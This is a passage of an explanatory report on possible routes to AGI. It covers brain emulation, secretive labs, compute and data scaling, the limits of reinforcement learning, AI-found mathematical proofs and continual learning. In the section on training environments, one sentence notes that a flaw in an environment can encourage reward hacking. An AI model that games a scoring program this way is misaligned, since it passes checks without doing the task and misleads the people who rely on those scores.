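Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain with very simple neurons. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires if the total, which fades over time, passes a threshold. They used the number of synapses between two neurons to set the strength of their connection. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a real fly feed.

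In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a simulation of this kind to a virtual fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Separate software worked out the leg movements, so the brain model mostly selected behaviors and didn't control each muscle. The brain model's connections also stay fixed, so the virtual fly can't learn. An emulation would have to learn to count as AGI, and to build one that can, researchers would need measurements from living brains as well as the wiring.

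The next target is the mouse brain, which Eon Systems wants to emulate. The nonprofit E11 Bio is developing cheaper ways to trace neurons. This work might also help Byrnes's hypothetical small team, which could find the cortex's learning algorithm in a mouse connectome long before anyone can scan a human brain.

### Laboratories that keep their methods secret

Some laboratories say they're looking for a new way for AI to learn but publish almost nothing about it. The best known is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in 2024. It had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 and plans to release no products until it has built superintelligence.

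In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that today's models generalize much worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice, while a model needs vast numbers of examples and still makes mistakes no person would make. Sutskever said he had ideas about what was missing but couldn't discuss them freely.

Jerry Tworek came to a similar view after helping to lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models. He reportedly once believed that scaling reinforcement learning on top of language models would lead to AGI. After leaving OpenAI in January 2026, he said that models trained this way become very good at the tasks they are trained on but don't generalize far beyond them. He also said that a model that can't recover from a failure isn't AGI.

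Tworek's change of mind deserves attention because he had seen the method's results from the inside and had reasons to defend it. METR's finding that judgment improves more slowly than coding also fits his view. But he is now raising money for an alternative, and language models have improved quickly since January.

The alternative is Core Automation. In January The Information reported that Tworek was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion for the company, which would train a model that keeps learning from experience and needs about a hundredth of the data that current models use. It would look for replacements for the transformer and perhaps for the standard training method. The company hasn't publicly explained how it would achieve these goals.

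Unlike an idea that merely lacks evidence, a moonshot has a mechanism that other people can examine, and some possible result would count against it. LeCun's bet would look worse if better data and longer training stopped improving JEPA robots. The case for brain emulation would be seriously weakened if a simulation of a complete, carefully measured worm brain still failed to behave like a worm.

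Byrnes's proposal is harder to test. He expects the right algorithm to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, so a lack of results is only weak evidence against his proposal. But a language model that built a billion-dollar company by itself would refute his one clear prediction.

Outsiders have no such test for SSI or Core Automation. Their funding shows that investors trust the founders, who have good records, and perhaps that the investors have seen something in private. That isn't enough to call either company's chances of success low or high. Outsiders could start to estimate those chances if either company described its learning method or demonstrated a model that learned to drive in ten hours.

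## Will compute, data and money keep improving language models?

Language models have improved because developers kept adding computation, data and better algorithms, and found the money for all three. Genewein and colleagues think this could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would make effective compute about a thousand times what it is today. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, think the growth is already running into local grid failures, heavy water use and diminishing returns from data. They also point out that most of the energy now goes into running models, which uses energy for every question, rather than into training them once.

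### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates. Better chips give about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. The product is

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

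which they round down to ten.

The physical part of this growth may have slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the past year's growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold, compared with 3.75-fold a year from Genewein and colleagues' first two factors. At the lower rate, effective compute would grow about eightfold a year, and a hundredfold increase would take 2.2 years instead of 1.9.

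That delay is short, and the uncertainty about algorithms matters more. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of sixfold yearly gains from algorithms, which would put the total at about 16-fold even with the slower chip growth. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates gains of 16- to 60-fold a year, but for matching a level that some model has already reached. A follower can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, so this estimate is better evidence of how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls than of how quickly new abilities arrive.

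The gains from better algorithms and more computation are also hard to separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical network design that saves 10% on a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. If many improvements behave like this, a company that stopped enlarging its runs would also lose some of the progress it now credits to algorithms.

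A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips, but only for a while. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Total capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, so at these rates Anthropic's share would rise by at least half every year.

### Frontier models with surprisingly small training runs

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the operation count includes reinforcement learning.

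Outside estimates say GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. These Claude models therefore used less than five times as much, although the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, which would give a 64-fold increase in three years. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s working at 40% of their full speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost around $140 million, which isn't very expensive by these companies' standards.

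The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks they probably used more than 10²⁶. But Nesov had also guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models and now considers that too high.

The disclosure weakens forecasts of AGI based on when someone could afford a training run of a chosen size. It equally weakens the argument that progress must end once runs stop growing. Kaplan thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure.

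Compute still matters a great deal, because most of it doesn't go into the final run. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

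If AI agents made the research workforce ten times as productive while compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If compute also grew tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the growth in research compute.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI's growing role in algorithm research to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much larger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Tadepalli's model allows for that, but it also implies that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow progress long before anyone ran out of chips for a final training run.

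### Does reinforcement learning keep paying off?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that language models had already made the gains that reinforcement learning could deliver with little compute. Much of his analysis relies on charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model.

A reasoning model can beat its base model because training has improved its reasoning, or because it now writes longer answers. Ord separates these effects by comparing the two models at the same answer length. Any advantage at equal length comes from better reasoning, and the rest of the advantage comes from the extra tokens. In one comparison, the trained model could make good use of answers about 30 times as long, and the extra length contributed much more than the better reasoning. A company pays for training once, but it pays for the extra tokens every time someone uses the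 model.

On the AIME mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. Ord found similar results for several other models and benchmarks. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score follows an S-shaped curve. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, and each tenfold increase there adds about 30 points. This is probably because problems vary enormously in how much thinking they need. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 lets the model solve one batch of problems, and the next batch of that size may need 100,000.

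The line for RL training was half as steep. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much.

Companies could afford tenfold increases in RL at first because they were spending so little on it. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs one. Ten times as much RL raises the total from 101 to 110. But once RL also costs 100, ten times as much raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point.

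Ord also estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, and earlier studies suggested that this improved performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. In Ord's own comparison, RL needed twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference did for the same improvement, which makes six instead of three. This estimate is the least certain part of the analysis because it combines rules of thumb from different models and tasks.

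Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured RL more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted this curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate before RL, C is the RL compute, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1. The model reaches 40% when C equals M and about 56% with ten times as much compute. A further tenfold increase adds only about three percentage points.

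In one respect this is worse for RL than Ord's analysis, because the ceiling can be far below 100%. But Khatri and colleagues also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe and the base model, and was higher for a larger model. Ord's lines describe the recipes behind o1 and o3, but developers can switch to a recipe or base model with a better curve. The curves also make RL less risky, because the early part of a run that continued to 100,000 GPU-hours predicted its final result.

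OpenAI's older models show how much RL can add. The table gives their pretraining loss and their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports both sets of figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, and that much of the 22-point difference in their scores came from RL. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. The gains from RL came during the phase that Ord described, when they took little compute, so they don't refute the prediction that further gains would take much more.

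Results from 2026 are a better test. RL now often uses at least as much computation as pretraining, and capabilities have kept improving quickly. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5, released in June, scored 169.9, the later Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, and an unreleased model from November scored 186.3.

RL doesn't account for all of the progress, because pretraining also improved. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although Ord had described pretraining as stalled. METR didn't find a matching acceleration in capabilities, so faster progress in prediction doesn't translate directly into faster progress in what models can do.

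gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it fixed the problem it could apply two years of research and a lot of spare compute at once. On that view, the pace should slow after the backlog runs out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks there could be a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to Lorica.

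*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread dating from 2024, suggests a similar explanation for Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and so did Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got its boost from large-scale RL a year later. If both explanations are right, the recent pace reflects two separate boosts, and neither company can count on getting the same one again.

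Ord's concern about the cost of long answers is reasonable, but that cost is falling. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, in a little over three years, an answer that takes a hundred times as much computation will cost what an ordinary one costs today. The hundredfold increase is therefore a serious obstacle for a company that wants the better answers now, but a smaller one for the LLM-first route over a decade.

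### Is there enough text?

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They adjusted the estimate for text quality and for training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued.

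Small training runs don't necessarily avoid the problem. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a run of 10²⁶ operations with Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. But companies train smaller models on much more text because small models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are trained at up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio. At 100 times the ratio, a run of the same size would use about 180 trillion tokens, more than half the stock.

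Patel and Han also tested how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with different combinations of the two, and compared the results on fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

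Since the two gains were mostly independent, they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the threefold rate in the effective compute calculation. Davidson suggests that many improvements only help in larger runs, which could explain the gap, since even the largest runs in this experiment used only 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Han themselves warn that careful filtering may matter less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

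If better data has driven most of the progress, pretraining could stall when there is no more text to collect and better filtering no longer helps. Companies now generate much of their own data, but when a model is trained on another model's text, rare information can gradually disappear, a problem called model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents. If a model reproduces that rate perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, there's a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a model trained only on those documents can't learn it. Keeping the human text in the training data helps prevent this.

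Belova and colleagues suggest generating data from sources that a program can check, such as formal proofs and databases of known facts. The program can then reject errors, but someone has to build the source first.

Developers also make training environments, in which a model practices a task and a program scores the result. For example, an environment might give the model a company's accounts and reward it for finding a hidden error. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, according to 机器之心, and a flaw in even one can encourage reward hacking.

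OpenAI's rapid improvement in 2026 is good evidence that the limited supply of text hasn't yet stopped pretraining from improving models. But OpenAI measured its loss on its own codebase, and code is unusually easy to generate and check. The results are weaker evidence about law, history or management, where bad synthetic data is harder to detect.

### Can revenue pay for the chips?

By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected only $90 billion by the end of the year. However, Radar Digital has reported stagnant revenue at OpenAI and a forecast that the company will burn $45 billion.

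The spending is much larger than the two labs' revenue. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) puts Nvidia's revenue at $115.8 billion for a single quarter, about 93% of it from data centers. At that rate, data center sales come to roughly $430 billion a year, more than four times the two labs' revenue in July. The comparison isn't entirely fair because many other companies buy those chips and use them for years, and some earn the money back through search, advertising or cloud services. But the buyers also have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff.

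Even if the current spending is profitable, it can't keep growing this fast for long. At 2.5-fold a year, $430 billion would become about $42 trillion in five years, more than a third of what the world economy now produces in a year. AGI might make the economy big enough to pay for that, but companies would need the money to build AGI in the first place.

Sarma and colleagues consider investment a useful signal because investors make informed bets with their own money. They also warn that nobody has independently validated the influential forecasts based on compute. Investors who read those forecasts may be funding the growth the forecasts predict, in which case their confidence adds little independent evidence.

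If spending on hardware stopped growing, the LLM-first route would suffer a serious setback but would be far from stopping, because companies would still buy chips every year. With chips improving 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold, and a hundredfold increase would take about three years instead of two. The slowdown would probably be worse than this, since better algorithms depend on experiments, and the compute available for research would also grow more slowly.

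### Electricity and the chip supply chain

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency expects annual use to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies and AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

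A single training run uses little of this electricity. A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s might take 0.1 terawatt-hours including cooling, about a five-thousandth of what data centers used in 2025. The pressure on supply comes from running an enormous number of experiments and serving more than a billion users.

Computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year would be almost 100 times as large after five years. Even if AI's electricity use grew fivefold over that time, chips would have to do about 20 times as much work per unit of electricity, an improvement of about 80% a year. Efficient chips and smaller models can provide some of that improvement, but electricity could well become a tighter limit than money.

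The agency also reports delays in connecting data centers to the grid, and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit). Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and the agency doesn't expect all of them to go ahead. Companies can move some projects elsewhere, since a data center for training doesn't have to be near its users. A shortage of memory or packaging is harder to avoid because it affects every location.

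### What a financing failure would do to the other routes

If AI investment collapsed, existing language models would still work, and anyone who owned chips could keep improving them. But a long slowdown would give the other routes time to catch up.

The other routes would lose funding too, because investors rarely distinguish carefully between kinds of AI company during a crash. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs have each raised over $1 billion, so they could probably continue until they needed to raise more. A company like Core Automation, which in January was still looking for its first large investment, might never get started.

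Laboratories that survived could benefit from cheaper chips and from researchers leaving the big companies. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, later internet companies got cheap access to fiber-optic cables that bankrupt firms had laid. Chips go out of date much faster than cables, so this opportunity would not last as long. Cheaper chips would help Ineffable most, since its agents need a large simulated world to learn in. Oak Lab and a small team looking for the brain's learning algorithm would gain less from them, but they need far less money to keep going.

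## Can language models keep learning and go beyond what humans know?

The LLM-first route won't reach AGI by adding chips if its models can only repeat what people already know. Critics from the other two camps say that a model that learned by imitating people can't discover anything new, that reinforcement learning (RL) only helps it use what it already has, and that frozen weights keep it from learning on the job. They could be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others, and the evidence from 2026 is strongest against the one about discovery and weakest against the one about learning on the job.

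### Discoveries in mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, driven by a smooth outside force. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the energy finite. If the speed doubles while the core shrinks to an eighth of its volume, the core's kinetic energy halves, because 2² × 1/8 = 1/2.

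OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company found the proof. Staff split many AI agents into groups and asked some to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. About 100 agents first took roughly 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents over from other famous problems, showed them that result, and used the coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

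GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

The agents had a good starting point. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built solutions that break down by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers. The combined force in their construction was too rough to meet the terms of the prize, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. OpenAI had also heard a rumor that someone had solved a prize problem, which made the search easier to justify. The rumor was about Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used AI on the version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI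 denies that its researchers or agents saw their work, but can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to October 18 and the Lean version to the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

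In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an "exotic" sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³. This function pairs each number with exactly one number, without jumps in either direction, but its inverse has a vertical slope at zero, so the pairing isn't smooth both ways. Other pairings of the line with itself are smooth, so one pairing that isn't smooth doesn't show that a space is exotic. A proof has to rule out every smooth pairing with the ordinary sphere.

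To prove that no smooth pairing exists between two spaces, mathematicians look for a difference in an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. The model found two routes to such a proof. One uses "lasagna modules", an invariant that Kim Morrison and two colleagues had defined. Morrison (2026) notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that this route has no Lean proof yet. The other counts objects called monopoles, and its proof was checked in Lean. The Lean proof covers the existence of one exotic sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers' further results, including that there are infinitely many such spheres, still depend on written arguments that specialists have only begun to examine.

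These results show that a system that began by imitating human text can discover things people didn't know. Imitation alone may not have been enough, though, since developers now also train their best models heavily with RL.

The proofs also come from mathematics, which has the unusual advantage that agents can try thousands of ideas and keep one that passes a check, whereas nobody can check a hospital's ten-year plan that way. They don't address Silver's flat-earth thought experiment, because mathematics needs no new observations and the model in that experiment would have to make them.

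The models can use existing tools brilliantly, but it is less clear whether they can invent new ones. The lasagna modules and the cascade of layers were both human ideas. Most human theorems also rest on inherited ideas, so this is a demanding standard, but a general intelligence that took over research would have to meet it. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reports that five days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a company could run such a search in private and technically solve the problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics. Tao was worried about the health of the field, but his warning also suggests that the most impressive future discovery would be an idea that other mathematicians adopt for their own problems.

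### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen old ones?

To find out whether RL gives a model new abilities, researchers compare the model before and after training with a measure called pass@k. They let the model try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After RL, it has a 60% chance of solving each of 70 of them and no chance of solving the other 30.

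| Attempts per problem, k | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 64 | 73% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt per problem. But the base model can solve more of the problems if it gets enough attempts, so in this example RL has made the model more reliable but narrower.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, RL training raised the average single-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The base models could solve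 almost all the problems that the trained models could, and they assigned high probabilities to the trained models' solutions.

A model with hundreds of attempts could guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard questions. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

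Yue and colleagues got a different result when they tested distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. The distilled model beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. This suggests that the small models could learn new ways of reasoning but weren't finding them through RL. Yue and colleagues suspected that the causes were poor exploration and the lack of long interactions with an environment. They tested only small, public models trained with the recipes of early 2025.

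RL can go beyond the base model, even though it can only reinforce what the model already produces. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that training can't reach any output whose initial probability is exactly zero, though a language model gives almost every token some small probability. AlphaZero's random network also gave every legal move some chance, but it couldn't play superhuman chess until after training. In practice, going beyond the base model depends on whether training finds its first successes in a reasonable number of attempts.

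Longer training can help with that. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia experiment, continued RL far beyond the usual length. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that this expanded what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but that progress plateaued on others.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a good explanation of why the two experiments seem to disagree. It tracked individual problems through training instead of only comparing totals. The model learned to solve a sizable share of the problems that the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. If a model gains 10 problems and loses 15, pass@256 falls even though the model has learned something new. When the updates came only from problems that the model had initially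 failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise found that hard problems expand a model's abilities the most, but that long training on them makes it forget easier ones.

New abilities can also come from improving old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that a long chain of reasoning fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 30-step solution about once in 44,000 attempts, so RL has almost no successes to reward. But it completes a five-step solution 17% of the time. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will complete the 30-step solution about once in five attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but a user would reasonably say it can now do something it couldn't before.

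The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that RL mostly improves a model's choices on tasks it can already do, and may produce new behavior on tasks just beyond its reach. That helps the LLM-first route, because each round of training can slightly extend the range of tasks the model can do. It helps less outside mathematics and code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites evidence that reasoning learned from checkable problems contributes much less to general question answering.

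### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

The skills that models lose during RL are a mild case of catastrophic forgetting, the much older problem that Sutton hopes to cure.

Even a network with two weights can forget one task when it learns another. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2, and training settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 0. Only w₁ affects that output, so training lowers w₁ to zero. The network now outputs 1 on task A. It had the capacity to do both tasks, with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, and would have found those weights if it had trained on the tasks together. It forgot task A because task B's data contained no information about which weights task A needed.

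Language model developers avoid most of this by mixing old data with new and training for a limited time. A system that learned continually would have to avoid it without stopping to relearn everything.

A language model would also have to stay able to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained neural networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of photograph apart. An ordinary network got 89% of the test images right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no hidden layers. The later tasks weren't harder, so the drop meant that the network had become worse at learning.

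Another experiment started with five classes of image and added more until there were 100. The network ended up less accurate than a new network that learned all 100 classes from scratch. Forgetting can't explain this, because the network continued to see images from the old classes. One cause is that some units stop responding to any input. Ordinary training can't revive them, because changing their weights slightly doesn't change the output.

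Continual backpropagation, the researchers' remedy, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. It keeps a running score for each unit,

u ← ηu + (1 − η) · |h| · Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's current output, the sum is over the weights that carry the output to the next layer, and η sets how slowly the score changes. A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.3 adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the average, so it is a likely candidate for replacement. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it changes nothing. The algorithm also protects it for a while so that it has time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning new tasks well for as long as the experiments ran.

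This is good evidence that a network can stay able to learn, but it doesn't establish Sutton's claim that forgetting is "totally curable". The score measures recent use, so with η = 0.99, a unit that has been silent for 1,000 steps has lost more than 99.99% of its score, even if it holds the network's only knowledge of something that comes up once a year. Sutton relies on separate step sizes for each weight to protect old knowledge, and researchers have shown that those work only in small tests. In *Automating Continual Learning*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) trained a network to do well on old and new tasks together so that it would learn its own way to avoid forgetting. None of these methods has yet kept a frontier-sized language model learning for months.

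### Can a model learn from its own notes?

LLM agents can already learn some things on the job by reading and writing text, without changing their weights. Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a brain-like algorithm, thinks this will never amount to real continual learning.

Byrnes asks us to imagine training a language model to imitate an agent that is itself learning. The agent updates its weights over millions of steps, which changes its behavior. The language model's weights are frozen after training, so to imitate the agent it would have to reproduce the effect of those updates in the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. Byrnes considers that impossible in practice.

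Byrnes illustrates the argument with linear algebra. Suppose developers removed every trace of the subject from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on it into the model's context. Byrnes predicts that the model wouldn't be able to solve tricky problems that go beyond the textbooks. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A person's brain changes over weeks of study, so sentences that were gibberish at first come to make sense. The model processes every new token with the same weights and a fixed number of layers, and it has to make sense of all of these concepts within those layers.

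People who replied to Byrnes pointed out that a model can write down what it works out. Its early layers could then easily absorb a good explanation of matrices, which would leave the later layers free to deal with eigenvectors. RL could reward the model for writing notes that later help it. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material, and that textbooks already contain good explanations.

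Nobody has run an experiment to settle whether language models can develop new concepts that build on one another through several layers. The Navier–Stokes agents built on one another's intermediate results for days, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Byrnes's argument. But those results used concepts that were already in the model's weights, and the mathematical results so far don't settle the disagreement.

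Byrnes's argument also leaves LLM-first developers the option of using ordinary code to collect an agent's experience and retrain the model on it. The argument applies to what a frozen model can do with its context, and Byrnes deliberately sets these retraining systems aside. If such a system worked, the learning would come from the training code, but that wouldn't matter to customers.

### Training for every job in advance

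Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' spending shows how far they are from AGI. They pay other firms to build training environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He reasons that this money is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't, because people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use.

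Patel describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it was easy to train a model to do this. But it isn't worth building a training program for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Most jobs include many such tasks, and they change from day to day.

The point about local knowledge is strong, and it fits the failures of coding agents inside OpenAI, which seem to come partly from missing background. The argument from spending is weaker, because a company might build Excel environments that customers will pay for this year even if it expects models to learn such skills by themselves in three years. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once and share the result with every copy of a model, but thinks people underestimate how much of a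 job is specific to one company.

A commenter on the essay replied that two things could substitute for human-style learning. With enough varied environments, a model might learn the general skill of arriving somewhere new, working out what to do and keeping notes. A large group of copies could also pool what they learn. If AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 10,000 copies doing that job would together collect it in a tenth of the time a person would take. The commenter admits that pooling fails for skills like winning a war, which nobody can practice in 1,000 places at once. It would also fail for learning the customs of a company with one office.

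Long context alone probably won't be enough for language models to keep learning. At 250 words a minute, a person would take in about 30 million words in a working year, or roughly 40 million tokens. A context window of a million tokens would hold a little over six working days. An agent therefore has to choose what to write down, and it may not know until months later which detail mattered.

The other option is to retrain often. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described a working system that does this. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the company kept training it on whether people accepted the suggestions, with about two hours between versions. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This is continual learning in a deployed product, but the model was learning one narrow skill and had millions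 of quick judgments to learn from. OpenAI did something related when it moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through the Navier–Stokes search.

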